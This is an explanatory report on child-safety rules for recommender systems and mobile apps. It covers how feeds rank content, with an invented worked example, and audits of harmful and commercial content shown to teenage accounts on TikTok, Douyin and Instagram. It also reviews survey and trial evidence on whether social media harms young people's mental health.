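# Age-appropriate design and child safety rules for recommender systems and mobile apps

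## What is age-appropriate design, and how does a feed choose what a child sees?

Age-appropriate design means building a digital service to suit the children who use it. The service is safe for children by default, so protection does not depend on a child or parent turning on a setting. The idea applies to social media, games and other mobile apps, the app stores that distribute them and, more recently, AI chatbots. Several governments have written it into law or into an age-appropriate design code, a set of design standards for services that children are likely to use. A child, or minor, is a person under 18 unless a particular law sets another age.

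*Personalization and Youth Online* (Hales and Hawkins, 2026), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, describes what could happen when a 13-year-old joins a platform. The platform would identify the user as a minor, apply more protective privacy settings, limit mature content and restrict the riskier kinds of social interaction. These protections would be on by default. If they were off by default, they would protect only the families who looked for them in a menu. If the child tried to loosen a setting, the platform would show a message explaining how the change would affect their privacy and visibility.

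Much of the regulation concerns recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the items a user sees. The stream of items it produces is called the feed. Recommender systems also suggest people to follow or talk to, according to *Recommender systems and search features*, a European Union guide for families from Better Internet for Kids. Children can hardly avoid these systems. YouTube Kids, for example, restricts search as a standard option, so its users find videos mainly through recommendations, according to Ungruh and Pera (2024), in *Ah, that's the great puzzle*.

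### How a feed is ranked

A large platform holds far more posts than it could score each time someone opens the app, so it selects posts in stages. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes these stages. Details differ between companies, but the outline is much the same on all the major platforms.

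The system first makes a quick, rough pass through all available items and picks a few hundred plausible candidates to rank later. On X, formerly Twitter, some candidates come from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of the service, and a single model ranks both kinds together, according to X's own documentation.

For each candidate, the model then estimates how likely the user is to like it or comment on it, and how many seconds they would spend watching. It bases these estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts. Users count as similar mainly because they have engaged with the same things. Age, gender, language and location help when an account is new, but matter less as the record of behaviour grows. Individual predictions are often wrong. Narayanan put the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5%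 on TikTok. Across a whole user base, though, the systems are good at finding the people who will respond to a niche video.

The rest is arithmetic. The system multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the items from the highest score to the lowest:

score = sum of (weight × predicted reaction)

The model learns the predictions from data, while people at the company choose the weights.

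An invented example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a service uses this formula, where P(like) is the predicted probability that the child will like the item:

score = P(like) + 2 × P(comment) + 0.1 × expected seconds watched

Three items compete for the top of the child's feed.

| Item | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected seconds watched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-diet video | 0.02 | 0.02 | 30 | 3.06 |
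| Football lesson, on a topic the child chose | 0.10 | 0.01 | 12 | 1.32 |
| Friend's post | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.00 |

The diet video ranks first because it holds the child's attention longest. Watch time contributes 3.00 of its 3.06 points, even though it is the item the child is least likely to like. The formula counts thirty seconds of watching the same whether the child is fascinated or alarmed, and it has no term for the child's choice of football as a topic. Nobody at the company had to decide that diet videos suit this child. Narayanan explains in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that engineers put very little human judgement about what makes a good recommendation into these systems, and the software mostly finds patterns in behaviour.

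If the company dropped watch time from the formula, the order would reverse. The friend's post would score 0.40, the football lesson 0.12 and the diet video 0.06.

Real ranking formulas take this form. *What Makes TikTok Tick* describes a simplified version of TikTok's formula that The New York Times had reported. It has four terms, for liking, commenting, playing time and playing the video at all. Each term multiplies a prediction by what appears to be the value the company places on that reaction. YouTube ranks mainly on expected watch time. It ranked on clicks until 2012, but switched because misleading, often sexualised thumbnails had spread across the site.

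Actual weights are harder to find. Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, in 2023, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and X released new figures in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports the main ones from a Business Insider article: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying a post's link to share it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the code with AI's help, also lists a weight of 0.004 for each second of viewing. The blog is a weaker source than X itself, but its figures for likes, replies and copied links match Hutchinson's.

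With these weights, and counting a comment as a reply, the order of the three invented items would change, even though the child and the items are the same. The friend's post would come first with 0.42, followed by the diet video with 0.23. The football lesson, the only item on a topic the child asked for, would drop to last with 0.15.

Such numbers are easy to misread. Hutchinson infers from the large weight on copied links that X's system is mainly about driving shares. The blog's author offers a partly different explanation, based on comments in the code: people copy links far less often than they tap "like", so the predicted probability is tiny and needs a large multiplier to have any effect. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to the likes or reports that a post has already collected.

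Companies adjust the list after calculating the scores. On X, according to the blog, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts that the user does not follow lose a quarter of theirs. Separate rules can hide a post altogether. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes similar re-ranking for variety and quotes an earlier judgement that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". A real service might therefore demote or remove the diet video before any child saw it. Researchers use invented accounts to test whether services do so in practice.

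For most apps that children use, outsiders know the form of the ranking calculation but can only guess at its current weights. By early 2026, X was the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers found the release of little use for understanding how the service worked. Their assessment predates the August figures.

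### Implicit and explicit signals

The predictions draw on implicit signals, which the system infers from behaviour such as how long a user watched a video, and explicit signals, which the user gives deliberately, such as choosing a topic or tapping "show me less". Likes are a borderline case. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) follows the textbooks in counting a like as explicit feedback, since the user pressed the button deliberately. In a ranking formula, however, P(like) is a forecast of whether the user will press it, based on everything else the user has done.

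Implicit signals came to dominate for practical reasons. *Agentic AI* (2026) traces the case for them to a 2008 paper by Hu, Koren and Volinsky: users generate far more implicit signals than ratings, the signals avoid the ambiguity of rating scales (one person's four stars are another's three), and they record what people do rather than what they say. Narayanan calculated that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

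According to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, companies also have a commercial reason to tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits, because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers. And a ranking system needs feedback on every item. A watch or a skip provides that, but nobody has a good way to measure how one video affected a user's satisfaction over the following year.

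If a child asks for football and then watches the diet video to the end, a defender of implicit signals can say that the watching revealed the child's real preference. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues instead that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so a system trained on them learns what people react to, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by researchers and industry specialists, also treats clicks and likes as weak evidence of long-term value to the user. The institute's summary of the report for American policymakers adds that platforms would need other data, such as surveys and stated preferences, to find out what users value over the long term. The objection seems right, but it does not show that stated preferences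 are always the better guide, since people also ask for things that they then ignore.

Platforms can use both kinds of signal for profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's interests or behaviour. Each predicted reaction in the worked example is an instance of profiling. A system can act on a trait without asking about it. When some Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match film thumbnails to their race, the company replied that it never asked for anyone's race. Narayanan saw no contradiction, because software can reconstruct something close to that category from viewing history alone. It can do the same for age and gender. A feed could in principle also respond to a teenager's worry about weight, even if its code contained no label for that worry.

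A non-personalised feed does not use profiling. It might show posts in date order, or only posts from accounts that the user follows. In a feed limited to followed accounts, the child would see the diet video only if they followed an account that posted it.

The same profiling technique may serve different purposes. Hales and Hawkins compare a learning app that records which lessons a pupil has finished, so it can offer the next exercise, with a social platform that records every scroll and pause to keep the user there longer. They warn that broad limits on data could also disable protections for children, since a service has to know something about a user to treat a 13-year-old differently from an adult.

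### Why childhood makes a difference

Adults also watch things they would rather not have watched, but children are less able to do anything about it. Hales and Hawkins note that children's capacity for self-regulation and impulse control is still developing, which makes it harder for them to put down a feed that engineers have tuned to keep them watching. Watch time is therefore presumably an even less reliable guide to what a 12-year-old wants than to what an adult wants.

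Children also have little say over the defaults. Adults write the terms, choose the ranking weights and decide which settings are on when the app first opens, and a child may not know that a setting exists. If a service asks new users only for a date of birth, a child who enters an earlier year gets an adult account with adult settings. Age-appropriate defaults don't protect that child unless the service has another way to tell how old its users are.

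Most recommender systems were built around adults. Ungruh (2025), in *Are Recommender Systems Serving Children?*, notes that children are usually a small minority in the data researchers use to develop these systems; one of the best-known film-rating datasets contains 222 users under 18 and does not give their exact ages. Even so, children in Ungruh's analysis of music listening generally received suggestions that fitted their tastes well. An item can match a child's tastes without being suitable, and Ungruh proposes that developers test for taste and suitability separately.

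Regulators and researchers commonly sort the risks into four classes:

- Content risks come from what a child sees, such as the diet video or violent footage.
- Contact risks come from who can reach the child, for instance when a service suggests an adult stranger as a friend.
- Conduct risks come from what children do themselves, including bullying and dangerous challenges.
- Consumer risks come from treating the child as a customer, through disguised advertising, pressure to spend or the commercial use of personal data.

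A recommender system can contribute to all four, because it selects people and products as well as videos. Lost sleep and hours of scrolling don't fit neatly into any of them. Hales and Hawkins divide the risks of personalisation into six themes, one of which is disruption to well-being.

Personalisation also benefits children. It can lead a teenager to reliable health information they would not ask a parent for, connect a child in a remote area with others who share an unusual hobby, match books and maths exercises to a pupil's level, and show captioned videos to a child who is hard of hearing.

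Anyone who writes rules in this field has to decide who counts as a child and what changes for those users. The first decision includes the age limit and how a service establishes a user's age. The changes range from a safer default or a feed ranked on fewer signals to a ban on holding an account.

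## What do recommender systems show children?

Evidence about children's feeds comes from three sources: tests with invented accounts, information from real children, and companies' own research.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers open an account with a made-up date of birth, give it a habit, such as lingering on fitness videos, and record what the service recommends. If two accounts differ only in their stated age, age probably explains any consistent difference between their feeds. Researchers cannot get that kind of control with real users. But no child takes part, so an audit cannot show how many children behave like the account, or how they react to what they see.

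Researchers can survey children or ask them to download their history from a platform and donate it. Donated histories would show children's real feeds without relying on memory, as surveys do. Both methods require researchers to handle consent and privacy carefully, and Ungruh lists the shortage of opportunities for user studies among the main obstacles to research on children and recommender systems.

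Companies can match a teenager's survey answers to the posts that teenager saw. They also decide what to study and what to publish. Facebook warned in its annotations to the slides of an older internal study of Instagram and mental health that the method could not support statistical estimates or causal claims.

European Union law requires the largest platforms to have independent audits every year, but these have so far added little to what is known. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, which are poorly suited to software whose output changes with each user's behaviour.

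### Advertising that the law does not count as advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. The act counts a video as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it. Unless a cosmetics company pays TikTok for promotion, the ban does not cover videos the company posts on its own account or pays an influencer to make. EU consumer law prohibits hidden marketing, but it does not specifically require platforms to stop using profiling to show such videos to minors.

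Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) studied teenagers' feeds in *The DSA's Blind Spot*. In December 2025, they ran pairs of TikTok accounts through German internet connections. Each pair had one account for a 16- or 17-year-old and one for a 20- or 21-year-old, with the same gender and a shared interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. They dropped a fourth pair, on politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. After a day of training, each account scrolled for an hour a day for ten days, watching, liking and bookmarking every video on its topic and skipping the rest.

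The six accounts received 7,095 videos. An AI model classified 1,346 of them as commercial. Two researchers checked a sample of 113 videos and agreed with the model's category about 90% of the time.

The minors received 28 formal advertisements, the kind covered by the ban, while the adults received 515. The minors' few formal advertisements showed no consistent match with their interests, so TikTok appeared to be complying with the law. The minors also received 237 promotional videos from creators and brands, however, and 223 of these carried no label saying that they were commercial. The match between these promotions and the accounts' interests was close:

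| Interest | Promotions matching the minor's interest | Same topic among other minors' promotions | Promotions matching the adult's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 91.9% | 5.6% | 64.2% |
| Fitness | 88.9% | 5.2% | 91.8% |
| Gaming | 93.2% | 0% | 88.2% |

Solarova and colleagues describe this profiling as five to eight times stronger than the profiling in adults' formal advertisements. That comparison is between different kinds of content as well as different age groups. Creator and brand promotions in adults' feeds were also closely matched, though less so for beauty.

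An account that likes every beauty video will get a feed full of beauty videos, many of which sell something, so the match doesn't show that TikTok chose these videos because they were commercial. Promotions of all kinds made up 26% of the 16-year-old beauty account's feed, compared with 5% and 6% for the minors' accounts interested in fitness and gaming. For the child, the result is still much like targeted advertising, usually without a label. The finding rests on only three minors' accounts, but occasional classification errors can't explain such wide gaps between them.

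### Harmful videos in ordinary scrolling

In the largest recent study of harmful recommendations to minors, a Chinese study titled *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran simulated teenage accounts on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and its rival Kwai. Some accounts started with no history. Others were first used to like 10 to 20 ordinary videos and follow 30 to 50 typical creators, on subjects such as campus life and study tips. The researchers then recorded the recommendations each account received, without liking or commenting.

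The researchers' software classified 10,268 (6.11%) of the 168,165 videos collected in July, October and December 2025 as potentially harmful to teenagers. They counted only videos that featured or targeted adolescents. Just over half of the flagged videos sexualised minors, with content ranging from suggestive dancing to nudity. Another 16.8% showed life-threatening stunts, 10.4% promoted smoking, drinking or other unhealthy habits, and 3.8% showed self-injury or extreme body modification.

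The 6.11% figure may be too high. In testing, the software wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless videos, and nearly all the videos in a feed are harmless. At the same error rate in the real feeds, more than half of the flagged videos would be false alarms, and the true share of harmful videos would be about 3%. The error rate may well have been lower in practice, since Zhou and colleagues found no harmful videos among 8,551 collected in the apps' restricted Youth Mode, although those videos were presumably easier to classify.

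The harmful share fell from 14.6% in July to 2.9% in October on an account with no history, and from 12.9% to 3.1% on an account with some history. Software errors are a less likely explanation for this drop. The researchers attribute it to a national crackdown on harmful content for teenagers in September. With two accounts and no comparison group, they cannot rule out other causes, but the timing fits and the rates were still below 4% in December.

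An audit of TikTok in Europe produced much higher figures. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) registered accounts with ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, three for each combination of age and country. Each account scrolled through the main feed, pausing for a second or less each time, which gave TikTok almost no indication of the user's preferences. Of the sampled videos shown to the 13-year-old accounts, an AI model classified 24.5% as harmful in France, 27.9% in Italy and 23.7% in Sweden.

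The two studies defined harm differently, so their figures don't show that a European child's feed is several times as dangerous as a Chinese child's. Saffari and Pierri used 13 categories based on TikTok's rules, including gambling, alcohol and sexually suggestive videos of adults. Much of this material is allowed for adult users, and the Chinese study would have left most of it out. The AI model agreed only moderately with native speakers on a test set, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers gave the same model whole videos instead of eight still frames and a transcript, the share it labelled harmful rose by 3 to 12 percentage points.

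Comparisons within a study are safer because the same definitions apply throughout. Italian accounts had the highest rate of flagged videos at every age. The model flagged 42% of the videos that appeared only in Italy, but only 19% of those on Italian accounts that also reached accounts in the other countries, so the shared videos do not explain Italy's higher rate. Most of the additional flagged videos were sexually suggestive. The researchers could not tell whether Italian users post more such videos or TikTok moderates them less.

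### Does a younger stated age change the feed?

Audits disagree on whether recommender systems show different content to users of different ages. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) found minimal differences between youth and adult accounts in preliminary results. According to Saffari and Pierri's summary, *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) found that accounts aged 13 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram encountered harmful content significantly more often than accounts aged 18. In China, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent difference between stated ages of 13, 15 and 17, but they had no adult accounts for comparison.

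Part of the disagreement may come from treating all harmful content as one category, which can hide differences between types of content. Saffari and Pierri separated the videos that TikTok restricts to adults from those it bans for everyone. In Sweden, adult-only material made up 8.6% of the 13-year-olds' feeds and 24.5% of the 40-year-olds'. In Italy, the figures were 17.2% and 26.7%. TikTok therefore appeared to withhold some of this material from younger users. Banned material showed no such pattern, and its highest share in the audit, 15.1%, was in the feeds of the Swedish 13-year-olds.

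### When an account lingers on sad videos

The audits above mostly describe a feed that has little data about its user. In other tests, researchers use an account to engage with distressing material and measure how far the feed shifts toward it.

Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes two such tests on TikTok. In July and August 2025, a researcher ran three accounts registered to 13-year-olds in France, rewatching videos about sadness or mental health and skipping the others. All three accounts received sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, nearly every video concerned mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did so within three hours of use. TikTok has said it prevents concentrations of content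 about sadness and hopelessness, but Amnesty found no sign of this in the feeds.

The organisation then replayed parts of one account's viewing history on 12 automated accounts. When sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, they made up almost 13% of the recommendations that followed. When they made up 7.6% of the history, their share of recommendations rose to 16%. These increases are less dramatic than they look because the original account had rewatched the sad videos and skipped those on unrelated topics, so sad videos made up much more than 4.9% of its apparent interests.

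TikTok also recommended far less of this material to the automated accounts than to the ones run by hand. Sad and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4% of their recommendations, which responded less to self-harm videos than to sad ones. Amnesty International offers two explanations: some of the original videos had disappeared, and a real phone may send TikTok more information than the automated set-up did.

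Higher figures come from accounts with more training. *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), by the British suicide-prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, used accounts that were registered to a 15-year-old girl and had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. In May and June 2025, 96% of the 342 videos they received on TikTok and 97% of 300 on Instagram met the charity's definition of likely harm. The definition included themes of hopelessness that might be harmless in one video but risky in large numbers. The charity says its research does not represent what a typical child with these interests would see. The results do show that neither service mixed in much other content, even for accounts registered to a 15-year-old.

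Those tests took place just before Britain's new child-safety duties came into force. A year later, People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (2026) reported that British test accounts registered to 13-year-olds still received posts glorifying suicide, self-harm and anorexia.

Feeds follow some interests more strongly than others. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) trained 68 American accounts on cooking, US politics, vaccination, climate change or the flat-earth theory. TikTok strongly followed an interest in cooking or politics, but moved accounts interested in vaccines or climate change towards more neutral videos. The accounts had stated ages of 18 to 24, so the results may not apply to children. They suggest that a company can limit how strongly its feed follows particular subjects,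 and that a rabbit hole on one subject is poor evidence for rabbit holes on all subjects.

### What real teenagers see

Feeds became a public issue in Britain because of the records of Molly Russell, who died by suicide in 2017, aged 14. In 2022 the coroner, the official who investigated her death, found that harmful content on social media had made a "more than minimal" contribution to it. According to a Politico report cited by Amnesty International, she had viewed 16,000 Instagram posts in her last six months, and roughly 13% of them, or around 11 a day, related to suicide, depression or self-harm. A representative of Meta, which owns Instagram, told the inquest that the content was "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online.

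Zhou and colleagues surveyed 683 pupils aged 12 to 17 at two Chinese schools, using paper questionnaires in class. More than two-thirds in every age group said they had seen at least one of the study's types of harmful content. About half of those aged 14 and 15 reported seeing life-threatening stunts, and about half reported seeing videos promoting unhealthy habits.

Such answers record whether a pupil has ever seen something, not how often, so they are consistent with a feed in which 3% or 6% of videos are harmful. At those rates, someone who watches 100 videos a day would see about three or six harmful ones.

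Most of the pupils were not very troubled by such material. Among those aged 14 and 15, 64.7% said it rarely or never made them uncomfortable. The researchers suspect that teenagers have come to treat it as normal, but some pupils may not have found the videos harmful. About a third of those surveyed reported a strong effect on their emotions and values, which an average across all the pupils would hide.

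Meta's researchers looked at a similar minority directly, in an internal study that the company had not published. Reuters disclosed it in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), and the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle carried the full story, including the figures, under the same headline. The researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then examined by hand a sample of what those teenagers had seen over three months.

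Posts that were "eating disorder adjacent" made up 10.5% of the content seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of the content seen by the others. Meta used this term for posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. A broader group of sensitive posts, including those about risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

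Most of this material did not break Instagram's rules. Meta's existing screening tools, which checked for rule violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content, and the company had only just begun building a tool to detect it. A Meta spokesperson said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers on Instagram.

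This is the strongest evidence here about real feeds, because the researchers could see both the posts and the teenagers' answers. They stressed that they could not tell whether Instagram made some teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad looked for such posts. A separate body of research examines whether exposure makes children ill.

### The child's choices and the system's

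The same uncertainty affects most findings about feeds, because what a child sees reflects both the child's interests and the ranking formula.

Accounts with no history come closest to showing what a system recommends without the influence of a child's choices. Amnesty International's accounts were shown sad videos before the researcher had reacted to anything, and in July 2025 the Chinese account with no history received slightly more harmful videos than the one with an ordinary teenage history. Researchers can dispute the labels on many of these videos, and therefore the exact percentages, but it is much harder to dispute that some unsuitable material reaches minors who have not asked for it.

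Searching is a more deliberate choice than watching a feed. When Saffari and Pierri's accounts searched for words related to harmful subjects, 35% to 56% of the results were harmful. For the 13-year-old accounts, 24% to 35% of the results were material that TikTok restricts to adults. After the searches, the accounts' feeds were about as harmful as before. The feed of a child who also watched the results to the end might change, since feeds respond to watch time.

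Trained accounts clearly show how recommender systems respond when a user watches distressing material, but they exaggerate the size of the response. No child rewatches every sad video and skips everything else for hours. Real teenagers have several interests, friends who send them things, and years of viewing history, any of which could weaken the effect or, for a child in distress, strengthen it. Tests by different organisations have found that watching more distressing material can bring more of it, which is consistent with how ranking works, but the speeds and percentages they measured apply only to the accounts they used.

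Some of the more striking claims rest on very little evidence. Zhou and colleagues report that just reading the comments under harmful videos raised the share of harmful videos in a feed to 51% the next day. This happened on one account, where the share was already 32% on the day of the reading, up from 4% in October.

Meta could separate the effect of teenagers' own choices from the effect of its recommendations by changing the recommendations for a random group of users and recording what they then looked for. Outside researchers cannot run that experiment on Instagram.

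## Do recommended feeds harm children?

Public argument about feeds and children's mental health often runs four claims together:

- Children who use social media more have worse mental health, on average.
- Social media use causes some of that difference.
- The recommender system, or another design feature, does the damage.
- Some children are at much greater risk than others.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Large surveys support the association. Experiments, mostly in adults, give some support for a causal effect. Very little research separates the effects of the recommender from those of everything else a child does on a phone.

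### Heavy use and poor mental health

*Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* (Pickavance, O’Nions and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England, during the 2023–24 school year. The pupils reported spending a median of 3.36 hours a day on social media. The researchers also had 5,399 pupils' answers to a 25-question scale of anxiety and depression. After they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and special educational needs, each extra hour of daily use was associated with a 1.21% higher symptom score.

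For an individual child, that is a small difference. Someone who spends three more hours a day than a classmate would score about 3.7% higher on average, for example 51.8 instead of 50. The scale's threshold for clinical concern is 70, and few parents would notice a change of two points.

Across a whole school, though, a small shift takes some pupils over the threshold. In Bradford, 10.7% were above it. The researchers calculated that if the link were entirely causal, a three-hour daily limit would reduce this to 9.45%, or about 13 fewer pupils in a school of 1,000. A one-hour limit would reduce it to 8.45%, which would still leave about four-fifths of the cases.

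A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether social media use or unhappiness came first. Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, followed about 2,350 London pupils from the age of 11 or 12 until they were 13 to 15. Pupils who began with more than three hours a day on social networks had 1.70 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms two years later, compared with those who began with half an hour or less. The odds ratio for anxiety was 1.60. If 13 in every 100 light users developed depressive symptoms, an odds ratio of 1.70 would mean that about 20 in every 100 heavy users did. Pupils who began with one or two hours a day did not clearly differ from the light users.

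Shen and colleagues adjusted for the emotional and friendship problems that pupils had at the start. This makes it less likely that unhappy children had simply turned to social media, although a short questionnaire can miss much, such as trouble at home. The data are also old, as the pupils first answered between 2014 and 2016, when the questionnaire listed Facebook, Instagram and Twitter as examples of social networks.

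Age at first use shows a similar pattern. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* found that, among 365 adolescents, those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But age at first use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% in depression.

### What happens when people cut down

Randomised trials assign people at random to cut down on social media or carry on as usual, so unhappy people don't end up concentrated in one group. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled 10 such trials with 1,491 participants. Cutting down reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations, after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This means a typical person who cut down ended the trial with fewer symptoms than about 60%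 of those who carried on, compared with 50% if cutting down had no effect.

The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.41, and the trials' results differed by more than chance would explain. The trials could overstate the benefit because people know whether they have given up Instagram, and many expect to feel better without it. They could also understate it, because someone who quits alone may lose touch with friends who are still on the app, which would not happen if the whole class quit.

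The larger difficulty is the age of the participants. Pickavance and colleagues say the earlier experimental and quasi-experimental evidence they relied on came from adults using the platforms of the 2010s or before. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) also studied adults, though young ones. After a week's break from social media, their symptoms of anxiety fell by 16.1%, depression by 24.8% and insomnia by 14.5%. This was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Participants' total screen time rose slightly during the break, so a drop in overall screen time can't explain the improvement.

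Trials in adolescents began only recently. *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* tested whether 82 British pupils aged 13 to 18 would accept 21 days without smartphones and social media. The British government commissioned a larger but qualitative study, Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026*. According to ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*, 309 households tried one of three restrictions for a month: 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9 pm to 7 am, or removal of selected apps. Teenagers in all three groups reported better sleep and concentration. These reports are encouraging, but they give no estimate of the effect, and the families knew what the restrictions were meant to achieve.

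The IRL ("in real life") Trial in Bradford should provide much better evidence. Its organisers planned to start the full trial in autumn 2026 with 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, according to Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*. For six weeks, some pupils will use a phone app that caps their daily time on social media, while the rest will have no limit. The official registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, lists anxiety as the main outcome. The trial assigns pupils in groups instead of one by one, which should reduce the problem of quitting alone.

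*Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, uses a natural experiment to study cause. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so the economists could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges where it had arrived with changes at colleges still without it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The design is strong, but the study covers college students and a website very different from the apps children use now.

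### How a small average can hide a large harm

Many scholars would call an effect of around 0.09 standard deviations trivial. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* relays a reply from the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research group, that a small effect on millions of young people can still add up to substantial harm. The average may also hide very different experiences. Here are three invented groups of 100 children, all with the same average.

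| What happens to the 100 children | Average worsening, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 100 get worse by 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 get worse by 0.9, and 90 do not change | 0.09 |
| 20 get worse by 0.9, 10 improve by 0.9, and 70 do not change | 0.09 |

If a child in the middle of the class worsened by 0.09 standard deviations, that child would be worse off than about 54% of classmates instead of 50%. A worsening of 0.9 would raise that figure to about 82%. A study that reports only an average worsening of 0.09 cannot distinguish between every child worsening by that amount and one child in ten worsening by 0.9 while the rest stay the same. A finding of "small effects" is therefore compatible with serious harm to one child in ten.

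The effects probably differ between groups of children. Meta's internal study found that teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw about three times as much material related to eating disorders as other teenagers. In London, the link between social network use and the severity of depressive symptoms was stronger in girls. *Child safety online* (Fegert and Melchior, 2026), the report of the European Commission's expert panel, also identifies LGBTIQ+ teenagers, children with disabilities and children from poorer families as more likely to have bad experiences online.

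Much of this evidence shows that some children encounter more harmful material or abuse than others. There is less evidence on whether the same video or message harms these children more than it would harm another child. The distinction matters for design because a service can reduce exposure by changing what it shows, but to address vulnerability it would also have to collect sensitive data to identify which children are vulnerable.

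### Compulsive use

Hours of screen time are a crude measure, since a child can spend three hours talking to friends or trying and failing to stop scrolling. The best-known study of the difference, *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025), published in the medical journal JAMA, followed 4,285 American children for four years from an average age of 10. According to Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time*, the researchers counted use as addictive when children felt unable to stop, became distressed without the device, or used it to escape from problems.

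Nearly a third of the children showed increasingly addictive use of social media or mobile phones from age 11. Compared with children whose addictive use of social media stayed low, those whose addictive use increased had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviours, and those whose addictive use reached a high peak had 2.39 times the risk. Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with any of the outcomes.

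The study can't show that hours don't matter, because a child's screen time at 10 is a poor guide to the same child's screen time at 14. Newspapers and advocates have sometimes drawn that conclusion anyway. The study also doesn't show that compulsive use leads to suicidal behaviour. A child who uses a phone to escape from problems already has problems, so the questionnaire partly measures the distress it is supposed to predict. Even so, a doctor or parent would learn more by asking whether a child can put the phone down than by adding up the hours, and trials of feed design could sensibly measure compulsive use as an outcome.

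### Sleep, body image, self-harm content and unwanted contact

Lost sleep is the most plausible route from heavy use to low mood. Shen and colleagues estimated that short sleep and trouble falling asleep accounted for 11% to 33% of the associations they found. But they measured sleep and social media use at the same time, so some of the children may have picked up their phones because they couldn't sleep. Intervention studies are more persuasive. Fegert and Melchior report that cutting screen use before bed, for example after 9 pm, has lengthened sleep and improved alertness the next day. The same would apply to any absorbing use of a screen at night, including a game or a chat with a friend.

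Evidence on body image comes largely from what girls report. *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) describes Instagram's own survey of 50,590 users in 10 countries, in which 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. In another internal study, about a third of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies and 22% said it made them feel better, though people who quote the first figure usually omit the second.

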